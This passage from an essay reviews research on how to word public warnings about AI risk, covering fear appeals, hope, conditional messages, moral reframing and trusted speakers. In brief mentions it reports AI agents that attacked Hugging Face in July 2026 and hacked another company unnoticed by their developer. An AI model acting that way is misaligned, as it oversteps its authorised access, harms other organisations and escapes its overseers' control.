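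Messages had a larger effect when they described a severe threat likely to affect the audience, and when they included a statement about efficacy. Leaving that statement out seems to have weakened messages without making them harmful. Albarracín, in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), concludes that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

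*Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, set much stricter criteria for including experiments. They had to vary threat and efficacy independently and measure what people did rather than what they said they would do. Only six qualified. In these, raising the threat increased action by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, and raising efficacy increased action by 0.71 when the threat was high. Neither had a reliable effect when the other was low.

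Fear without efficacy may backfire. People with high threat and high efficacy acted 0.31 more than people with high efficacy alone and 0.71 more than people with high threat alone, so people with only the threat acted about 0.40 less than those with only the efficacy. Either efficacy did some good by itself or fear did some harm by itself, and six studies are too few to tell which.

Researchers still disagree about whether frightening messages work, and so do health organisations. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that a 2018 paper by Gerjo Kok and colleagues, which argued that such messages work only in very rare cases, drew seven published responses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

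Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and made them more likely to look for information and to intend to get vaccinated. The effects on attitudes were larger than those on intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, adding a frightening element to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

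Campaigners can therefore use fear with some confidence if they want people to tell a pollster that AI is dangerous. They have less evidence that fear will get people to phone a senator, and more reason to explain what the call would achieve.

Health research may also understate the risk that frightening messages backfire in politics. Frightened Republicans who would rather not believe a warning about AI can repeat the president's claim that the danger is a hoax, while frightened patients who would rather not believe their doctor have to come up with their own excuse. Fear without a remedy might therefore backfire more easily in a polarised audience than in a clinic, but these health studies can't show whether it does.

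### Fear, hope and a mixture

In 2023 Johanna Roniger, a master's student at Oxford, tested the tone of AI warnings. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or people lost control of them. One article described only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

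The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the frightening article called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who called the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect.

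Roniger then asked about two remedies. Of the three articles, the frightening one most increased support for a six-month pause on some AI development. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. The second remedy was a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for the agency compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three articles didn't differ significantly. With about 300 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 8 percentage points or more. The hopeful article's lead may therefore be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real, moderate advantage.

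If the hopeful article's lead in support for the agency was real, it probably didn't come from feelings of hope, because people who felt more afraid were also more likely to support the agency. Readers also found the hopeful article more credible and thought regulation was more likely to work. These findings fit Witte's model, in which fear creates the wish to act and efficacy directs it towards a remedy. This would also explain why the hopeful article raised support for the agency but not for stopping everything. Someone who has just read about promising safety work has a reason to want an agency that enforces it, but less reason to want everything stopped.

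The evidence for this explanation is weak because Roniger randomly assigned the articles people read, but not their feelings or beliefs. Some people may have thought regulation would work because they already supported it. She also used only one article for each tone, so readers may have responded to another difference between the texts. She warned that she had tested many things without firm hypotheses. Her participants also had much less time to form opinions about AI than Americans had by 2026. The study is early evidence that tone matters, but it is a weak basis for choosing one tone over another.

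Both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Whether an article stirred emotion seems to have mattered more here than which emotion it stirred.

Alarm doesn't make people favour every kind of government action. *Paper Summary* describes an early study of how media coverage of extinction risk affected Americans and Dutch people. Those who became more aware of the risk widely supported a government role in regulating AI but didn't necessarily want the military involved in developing it.

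### Good news about climate change

Climate change researchers have found a drawback to hopeful messages that Roniger's study may have missed. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that people who read about progress in reducing carbon emissions saw climate change as less of a risk, and felt less distressed about it, than people who read a gloomier account. As a result, they were less motivated to help cut emissions.

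Roniger's hopeful article, by contrast, still raised people's estimates of the danger above those of the control group. This is probably because Hornsey and Fielding's participants already knew about climate change, so good news could only make the problem seem smaller than they had thought. Many of Roniger's participants were probably meeting the idea of an AI catastrophe for the first time, so she had to tell them about the problem before she could describe promising work on it.

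If this is right, hopeful messages about AI have become riskier since 2023, because far more people have now heard the warning. The effect of a hopeful message also depends on what it claims. "Independent tests would catch dangerous models" makes people more confident that testing would work, while "Companies already catch dangerous models" makes the danger seem smaller, which weakens the reason to demand tests.

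### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics who stress the present harms of AI have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from biased systems, misinformation and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people altogether. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

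In each experiment, one group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group saw headlines about AI's present harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in subject.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers, compared with the control group. Capability is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other two measures are from 1 to 10. "Not clear" means the result could easily be due to chance after a correction for the number of tests, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no result.

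| Belief about AI | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential catastrophe | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing present harms | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not clear) |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | – | +0.36 (not clear) | +0.07 (not clear) |
| Present harms would have a large impact | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not clear) |

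The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, three or four would probably have passed the usual test of significance by chance. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed the corrected threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The first experiment found the opposite of distraction, because people who had read about extinction also became more worried about what AI could do now.

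In the third experiment, people in all the groups thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and thought a catastrophe was less likely. But they rated the impact of the two about the same. So they were less worried about extinction mainly because they doubted it would happen, and campaigners who stress how terrible it would be are making a point people already accept.

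The experiments don't fully answer the critics, though. Their original complaint was partly about where legislators, journalists and donors direct their limited attention. A participant can give high ratings to deepfakes, job losses and extinction alike, but a Senate committee has time for only so many hearings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

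### Eighteen messages compared

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners who want a public movement should emphasise harms close to home rather than extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

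The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scores well if participants pick it as the most likely more often than as the least likely. Unlike a rating scale, this method prevents participants from calling every message important.

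Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children scored very similarly, so a campaigner who chooses that subject can worry less about the exact wording. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it came last in every demographic group is slightly too strong.

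MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. If one message would persuade 10% of its audience to sign a petition, another 9% and a third 8%, the third would usually lose, even though it works nearly as well as the others and much better than no message. A warning about extinction could therefore come last and still have an effect, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines clearly had one. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone signed anything.

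Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did very badly. Without it, the theme's average score would have been about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as the best and the worst about equally often. Better writing might have raised the score for extinction too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

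Jobs scored high, but people in focus groups rarely saw losing work to AI as a political matter, even though they cared a great deal about it. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In Witte's terms, they felt the threat and had a remedy, but not a political one. A campaigner who warns about jobs may therefore still have to persuade people that a law would help.

### Why extinction might be a hard subject

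Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction warnings. The first is terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI improving itself faster and faster feel unrealistic. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

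They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. The first explanation looks the weakest because it resembles the backfire that Albarracín and colleagues looked for and didn't find, although presumably few of the health messages in that review concerned human extinction.

A survey at Harvard is also weak evidence against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views the most.

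These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about human extinction, so they were not typical of the public, most of whom would not start at 50%. The study had no control group, and the researchers asked their questions straight after the event. Still, a blunt message about death did not make these listeners retreat into their existing beliefs. Perhaps getting people to listen is harder than persuading those who do.

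The third explanation, distance from everyday life, has better support. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from 2021 to 2025 and found little interest in "AI extinction", even around prominent events such as the 2023 statement. Searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after reports on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. Search data can't show what people wanted from regulation, but a death that any parent could imagine seems to have interested people more than two years of warnings about human extinction did.

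### Individual victims and imagined days

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested how short accounts of AI dangers affected concern about AI risks among 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote about four dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each danger had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics about the size of the problem. Participants reported their concern before and after reading one account.

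Concern rose after every story, but more after the stories about individuals. The difference was tiny, at 0.06 points, and the researchers' analysis links about two-thirds of it to vividness. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and people who found a story more vivid were more concerned. A chart caption in the researchers' summary gives the opposite result for vividness, but this is almost certainly a mistake. If the stories about individuals had been less vivid, vividness could help explain the extra concern only if it made people less concerned.

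The most compelling story was about someone poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only story about an imagined future; the others were based on news reports. So a danger can be vivid before it has happened if the writer can show it happening to somebody. Extinction is harder to describe this way because it would have billions of victims, but a writer can still tell the story of one of them.

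Experiments on other long-term risks show that vividness has a limit as a political tool. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI program that helped people imagine a disaster as an episode in their own lives, such as a day when satellites stopped working. Participants noticed connections they had never considered, for example that payments and navigation both depend on satellites. The program made the risk feel closer than an expert's text did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other.

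The program's effect on policy opinions varied much more between the two experiments. In one, support for protecting satellites against cyberattacks rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's text. In the other, support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and the program did not clearly outperform a writing exercise on an unrelated topic. The program made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, so closeness alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps protecting satellites is an obvious answer to satellites failing, whereas the benefit of science funding takes longer to explain. If so, this is another case of people needing a remedy that clearly fits the threat.

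### After the incidents of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues consider the 1983 television film *The Day After* as a counterexample to their argument, because it affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war although none had ever happened. They reply that the danger was not remote from experience, since two cities had already suffered nuclear attacks and many viewers remembered the bombing of the Second World War.

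By the same reasoning, extinction from AI should have become somewhat easier to discuss after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack killed nobody and is a much weaker example than Hiroshima, but it made an impression on even the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

The story of the attack also doesn't fit neatly into either category, present harm or distant catastrophe. The attack is recent and has a named victim, but it matters mainly as a preview of something worse. None of the 18 messages in the 2025 test could have mentioned it, and their low ranking may partly reflect how little campaigners could cite at the time.

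In polls from autumn 2026, many Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, which makes it hard to argue that most people refuse to think about the subject. The polls don't show that people would act on that risk before they acted on jobs. Few voters had ranked AI among their top issues earlier that year, and midterm campaigners mostly talked about data centres and the cost of living.

The October 2025 result no longer reflects how seriously people take the risk of extinction, but it may still reflect what moves them to act. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages, plus one about Hugging Face, would show how much of the old ranking still holds.

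A campaigner who mainly fears extinction may not want to lead with jobs and children, even if those messages still rank first. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will produce rules that also help against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. But they admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Those would protect some children but do nothing about an AI that escapes its developers' control. A less popular message could therefore be more useful if it leads to the right law, which MaxDiff scores don't measure.

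### Effects by party

Most of these studies reveal little about whether Democrats and Republicans respond differently. Trippenbach and colleagues do report that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which they attribute to a greater concern with security. They regard children's safety as a concern for both parties. These findings are useful for choosing a subject, but they concern which messages people prefer and don't show whether any message changed a Republican's mind.

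Roniger reported effects by age and sex but not by party. She did observe that in 2023 Republicans saw more risk than Democrats, as Pew also found that year, but supported regulation less. She suggested studying how to win them over. If her explanation is right, the obstacle then was Republicans' doubt that regulation would work, and frightening them further would have strengthened a belief they already held. Republicans are now the less worried party, so both their lower concern and their doubts about regulation may be obstacles. Ward and colleagues' summary has no results by party, and their participants came from three countries with different parties.

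Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology but do not report separate effects for the left and the right in their article. Their data are published, so another researcher could estimate these effects. Each group in the third experiment had roughly 600 people from the left and 600 from the right, so the analysis could probably detect a strong backlash among conservatives but might miss a mild one.

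## Ways to express hope without weakening the warning

Someone who thinks AI could cure diseases and could also kill everyone has to decide how to express both beliefs. Researchers have tested many ways of combining two sides of a case or fitting an argument to its audience, mostly on subjects other than AI. The choice usually matters less than campaigners hope. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 experiments on 30 such choices. The better option typically had an advantage equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, that would mean about 55% of those who read the better version and 45% of those who read the worse one.

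The better option doesn't win every time. For 28 of the 30 choices, the likely range of results in a new experiment included both gains and losses. These results measure differences between versions, so two versions can score about the same even if both persuade people well.

In 165 experiments with about 50,000 people, messages about what people would gain by acting worked about as well as messages about what they would lose by not acting. The hopeful "With safety tests, we could have new medicines" would therefore probably be about as effective as "Without safety tests, we could lose them".

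### Conditional messages

A conditional message should make people who hope for cures want safety tests too, since an accident could set research back. No well-known experiment seems to have tested whether this works for warnings about AI catastrophe.

The balanced politician in Battiston and colleagues' study, who increased demand for intervention, described good and bad outcomes without making one depend on the other. Research on personal goals is closer to a conditional message. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen asks people to imagine a future they want and then the main obstacle to it, a method she calls mental contrasting. People who do this tend to try harder if they think they can overcome the obstacle, and to let go of the goal if they think they can't. Imagining only the success often makes them try less. Losing weight is a very different goal from passing a law, but if the same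 is true of politics, a conditional message needs a condition that people think somebody can meet.

The wording of the condition also matters. "If companies test their systems, AI will cure diseases" makes testing sound sufficient. "AI can cure diseases safely only if companies test their systems" makes it necessary, but many listeners will still hear a promise, just as a parent who says "You can go out only if you finish your homework" will find it hard to refuse once the homework is done. A speaker who thinks tests would help but might not be enough has to say so.

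Conditional messages most obviously fail when people repeat the benefit without the condition. Amodei made this easy in "Machines of Loving Grace" by keeping the two far apart. Putting both in the same sentence makes the condition harder to cut. Conditional messages can also fail when the audience doesn't want the benefit, such as a world without work.

### Answering the other side

A two-sided message mentions the opposing case, and a one-sided message ignores it. The effect of mentioning the opposing case depends on whether the speaker then answers it. In *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), Daniel O'Keefe summarises his meta-analyses. In 42 experiments, messages that mentioned objections and refuted them did better than one-sided messages (a correlation of 0.08). In 65 others, messages that mentioned objections without refuting them did slightly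 worse than one-sided messages (−0.05). Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ranking using 17 messages.

In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, two-sided messages had no advantage on average. This is less discouraging than it seems, because the average combines messages that answered the objections with a larger number that didn't.

A campaigner who says "Some people think safety rules would hand the lead to China" and moves on has probably helped the other side a little. It would be better to add that America could require the same tests of any foreign system sold there, or that a short delay wouldn't use up the American lead. But if the campaigner has no good answer, raising the objection gives listeners who had never thought about China a new reason to oppose the rules.

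People with strong opinions may respond differently. Mengran Xu and Richard Petty found that the more someone's opinion rested on moral beliefs, the more a two-sided message helped open them to the other view. Emma Young, writing about this work for the British Psychological Society, concludes that speakers should clearly respect the reasons for the opposing view. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) extended the finding to strong opinions on less moral topics, in three studies with 963 people. Committed opponents already know the objections, so a speaker loses little by mentioning them and may gain some goodwill, though being open to a view is still far from agreeing with it.

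The effect of a two-sided message may also last longer in a polarised audience, where people soon hear the opposing case. In 1953, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis reported an experiment using messages about whether the Soviet Union would soon be able to produce many atomic bombs. Listeners who had heard only one side lost nearly all their new opinion once they heard the other, while those who had heard both sides from the start mostly kept it.

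A speaker can express hope while answering the objection that rules would delay cures. The speaker grants that AI may produce cures, then explains why testing the most powerful systems needn't delay them much. This takes the benefits seriously without suggesting that they settle the question.

### A specific remedy

Listeners who hear "We need more regulation" have to imagine the regulation themselves, and those who distrust government will imagine something they dislike. The conservatives in the Engagious groups preferred specific measures for this reason. In 18 experiments O'Keefe reviewed, detailed recommendations did better than general ones, with a correlation of about 0.10. In another 17, messages that stated their conclusion had about the same advantage over messages that left people to draw it themselves, even among people who initially opposed the speaker's view.

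O'Keefe and Hoeken found that presenting a remedy as more effective gave messages an advantage of roughly 0.20, compared with only 0.12 for describing a threat as more severe. These experiments mostly concerned health, but they suggest that a campaigner with one sentence to spare should use it to explain how the remedy works. "Independent testers could stop a training run" is more useful than another adjective about the danger. It also offers hope without promising that AI will benefit anyone. Roniger's hopeful article may have worked this way.

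A detailed proposal gives opponents more to attack. Few people object to safety in general, but a bill has to define which companies it covers, who inspects them and what happens if they refuse, and each of these can lose supporters. Also, if Congress requires companies to report incidents, legislators may consider the problem solved when the campaigner thinks reporting is perhaps a tenth of what is needed. The campaigner can avoid this by describing the measure from the beginning as a first step.

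### Values the audience already holds

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy using the audience's values, even if the speaker's side usually appeals to different ones. It draws on research suggesting that American liberals judge moral questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In an experiment by Feinberg and Willer (2015), conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex couples were "proud and patriotic Americans". Feinberg and Willer think advocates rarely argue this way because their own moral convictions make it difficult.

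Later results are less consistent. *Framing Morality*, a review of 57 randomised experiments, found that moral appeals can change attitudes and behaviour, particularly when they match the audience's values, but that non-moral appeals often did as well or better. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* calls the findings of one early series of studies mixed and says its design left unclear whether conservatives also respond to arguments about harm and fairness. If they do, campaigners may not need a separate conservative message. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested arguments about the 2016 presidential candidates in two studies. The second found no reliable evidence on two of its three measures that an argument's effect depended on the reader's ideology, and only borderline evidence on the third.

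The experiments in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* tested messages about AI itself, although these were meant to make people accept AI rather than fear it. The researchers wrote a text for conservatives saying that AI in health care would reduce disease, that innovation is an American tradition and that patriots should want a healthy country. They wrote another for liberals, saying that AI would make good care available more fairly. When they had earlier varied which single value a text appealed to, liberals' support changed but conservatives' didn't.

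Campaigners should at least measure their audience's values before choosing which ones to appeal to. In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the researchers first surveyed people about their values and mask use. People who cared most about harm and fairness were already more likely to wear masks, so messages based on those values would have reached people who needed no persuading. The researchers based their messages on loyalty to America and personal liberty instead.

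Appealing to patriotism is risky in messages about AI safety. "No American company should build a machine that Americans can't control" appeals to loyalty, but so does "America must build it before China does", which most listeners have heard far more often. A message that makes people think about national strength could increase support for building AI faster.

Moral language can also make compromise harder. Kodapanakkal et al., in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, gave Americans arguments against surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments both persuaded people, but the moral ones also led them to see the issue in more moral terms and made them less willing to compromise. Moral arguments may suit a campaigner who wants a total ban, but one who needs votes from both parties for an auditing law has good reason to talk about practical drawbacks.

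### Trusted speakers

Campaigners can also keep the message but change who delivers it. The best evidence comes from a month of online video ads about climate change, aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts, which Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported on in 2021. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman. Afterwards, Republicans in those districts were several percentage points more likely than Republicans elsewhere to accept that climate change was happening and that people were causing it. Because the videos also appealed to conservative values, it is unclear from the study how much of the effect came from the speakers.

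This suggests that a warning about AI might reach conservatives best through a general, a pastor or the head of a hacked company. Speakers from outside the AI industry can also express hope more easily than an AI executive. If a cancer doctor describes what AI might do for patients and asks for safety tests first, few listeners will suspect her of trying to sell shares in an AI company.

But speakers may lose standing with their own side by delivering the message. Inglis lost his party's primary in 2010, partly because he had accepted the science of climate change. A conservative who contradicts Trump on AI might soon be seen as a former conservative. Recruiting several speakers at once, including some who still support Trump on nearly everything else, would make them harder to dismiss in this way.

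### The FrameWorks experiments

The FrameWorks Institute, a Washington non-profit that advises campaigners on language, has published the most detailed advice on how to talk about AI. Its toolkit for progressive movements, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), rejects both "techno-optimism" and "techno-dystopia" as unproductive. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, stressing that people make decisions at every stage, and explaining how biased data lead to injustice. The sample message ends with the hopeful claim that people can "shape a different future" through public oversight and accountability.

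This advice is based on research in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) and its methods supplement. FrameWorks ran three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults, held 100 short interviews and six focus groups of six people each, and tested definitions of AI in a pilot survey of 250 people. According to the supplement, the experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction statement made AI catastrophe a familiar subject.

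In each experiment, some participants read a short text, which stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds, and a control group read nothing. There were 32 texts across the three experiments, so each group probably had about 225 people. FrameWorks combined the answers to related questions into scores from 0 to 100. The table gives the results FrameWorks reports in the supplement, as differences from the control group.

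| Main idea of the text | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data lead to biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0 and −3.2 |
| Biased data lead to biased results (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm (two measures) | between +2.8 and +7.2 |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4 and −6.2 |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 (no clear change) |
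| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0 |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 (borderline) |

These effects are modest, and some of the others are borderline too. FrameWorks tested 32 texts on five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons with a control group. About eight of those would look significant by chance alone, and the supplement mentions no correction for this. People are also quite likely to agree that AI is biased if they have just read that it is.

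The second experiment included almost exactly the comparison that a hopeful safety campaigner needs. One text criticised the present situation, in which companies put profit first and nobody holds them to account. Two others described a better future in which AI serves the public, one by explaining how people would make decisions and the other by describing the results. Two more each combined the criticism with one of these hopeful descriptions. FrameWorks asked all the groups whether they supported policies such as compulsory audits and a right to sue AI companies, and whether they were optimistic that society could reduce bias in AI. It could have estimated whether hope reduced support for regulation by comparing the group that read only the criticism with the groups that also read a hopeful description.

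FrameWorks has published the texts and the questions but no results for these five groups, and none for policy support in any of the experiments. It normally bases its advice on significant effects and doesn't recommend the hopeful texts, so those texts probably made no clear difference. With only about 225 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The combined texts were also about twice as long as the others, so some readers may have skimmed them. Publishing the missing results would take FrameWorks little effort and would be more useful to safety campaigners than most new studies.

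The recommended definition is a problem for anyone who warns about catastrophe. According to the main report, people who had said that AI might one day "take over" seemed reassured after reading that it is not conscious. FrameWorks counts this as a success because the definition pushes existential fears into the background and lets people think about what they can control. But a system can be dangerous without being conscious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal and worked together, which was a problem whether or not they felt anything. The toolkit, published a month after the attack, still advises against describing AI as if it had its own intentions.

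Campaigners can use the helpful part of this advice without the reassurance. Saying "People are choosing to build these systems, and people can choose to test them first" draws attention to human decisions and gives listeners some hope of influencing them. Campaigners can say this and still warn that the systems sometimes do things nobody chose. We don't know whether the talk of justice would help or hurt with Republicans, because FrameWorks doesn't report results by party, although it recorded party and about 40% of its participants leaned Republican.

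### Building defences first

Some public figures have combined hope and caution in a programme as well as in a message. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published the essay "My Techno-Optimism". He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does real harm, but he thought AI was different because it could end humanity or give a few people control over everyone else. His alternative, d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, is to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections, secure software and tools that help people judge disputed claims.

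In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a new weapon is 4 years away and the defence against it is 7 years away, so people will be exposed for 3 years. If everyone works half as fast on everything, the weapon arrives in 8 years and the defence in 14, so people are exposed for 6. Delaying only the weapon by 3 years, or speeding up only the defence by 3 years, removes the gap. By this reasoning, a general slowdown of technology could be worse than none. A pause limited to the most powerful AI systems could still help, because it would delay only the dangerous technology.

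Both proposals depend on telling the two kinds of technology apart. An AI that finds flaws in software helps companies fix them and criminals exploit them, and who gets it first may matter more than what it was designed for. AI safety research has the same problem. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety work, but it also helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, which intensified the race.

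Andreessen had in effect already rejected selective development. His manifesto lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a decades-long campaign to demoralise society. The founders of e/acc, who think regulators' models are far too simple, could also object that somebody would have to decide which technologies are defensive. Buterin partly avoids this by relying more on funding and voluntary work than on bans, so an accelerationist can fund vaccine research without conceding anything about AI.

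Supporters of a pause object instead that no defence would be good enough. In their 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligent AI would use methods that people can't foresee. If they are right, air filters and secure software won't save anyone. Buterin conceded much of this in a second essay in January 2025, writing that if superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up good technology isn't enough. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission each week.

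By 2025, d/acc included something close to a pause, though its name still sounds like acceleration. People who would ignore a "decel" may therefore consider it. But someone who knows only the name, or only the first essay, could support d/acc without realising that its inventor wants a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware.

### Picturing a good future

Other organisations ask people to describe a future worth having. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding contest in which teams imagined the year 2045. The rules required a world that was not a dystopia, where artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years and there had been no major war or catastrophe. Teams wrote a timeline and two stories about a day in someone's life. They also had to explain how their world had kept such powerful AI safe and under control, which made the hope in each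 entry conditional on solving that problem.

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, runs a similar programme called Existential Hope. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced that term in 2015, as a counterpart to existential risk, for the chance of events that would make humanity's future much better. In 2025 Foresight published two scenarios for 2035, one based on controllable "tool AI" and the other on d/acc. In both, people get many of the benefits of AI without building a superintelligence, which challenges the assumption that anyone who wants those benefits must also want the race to build one.

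These projects seem to have drawn few public replies from either camp, perhaps because they mainly reached people already interested in AI risk. Supporters of a pause could object that the contest's rules required teams to assume that AGI had arrived and nobody had died. A team could then cover international cooperation in a paragraph and spend the rest of its effort on details such as floating gardens. The institute itself has since campaigned for a pause and then for a ban on superintelligence, so its staff evidently didn't conclude that a good outcome was likely by default. Accelerationists could fairly object that Foresight's scenarios assume the cures don't need smarter machines, which they dispute.

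### One message in three versions

Medicine is a sensible subject for a hopeful message, because it is the benefit of AI that most Americans believe in. Here are three short versions:

- Promise only: "AI could help scientists find treatments for diseases that nobody can cure today. Patients are waiting, and better tools could bring those treatments sooner."
- Warning only: "AI could kill millions of people, or everyone, if its makers lose control of it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company before anyone at OpenAI noticed. Independent testers should check every powerful new system during training, and be able to stop it."
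- Conditional: "AI could help scientists find treatments for diseases that nobody can cure today, but only if people stay in control of it. If its makers lose control, it could kill millions of people, or everyone. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company before anyone at OpenAI noticed. Independent testers should check every powerful new system during training, and be able to stop it. Meanwhile, scientists can keep using the systems they have."

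What follows are predictions, based on the arguments and evidence in this and earlier sections.

Accelerationists would probably take the promise as support for building faster and assume the speaker opposes new rules. The warning would lead them to see the speaker as a decel and look for a motive. They might listen slightly longer to the conditional version, because its last sentence answers the charge that safety advocates forget the sick. The argument would then move to whether existing systems are good enough to find the cures. Some would quote only the first half of the first sentence.

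A conservative who is wary of bureaucracy would find the promise plausible but see no reason in it for government action. The hacking incident would make the warning more credible than an executive's forecast would. The conditional version gives her a benefit to protect, so she would probably support the tests a little more than after the warning alone. She might still imagine the testers as a new federal agency, so replacing "independent testers" with "private testing laboratories" might increase her support more than adding hope would, however much was added.

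A liberal who distrusts companies would hear the promise as an advertisement. He would accept the warning but doubt that anyone could make OpenAI obey the testers. The conditional version could persuade him less than the warning, because its opening resembles the promise. He would also ask who could afford the treatments.

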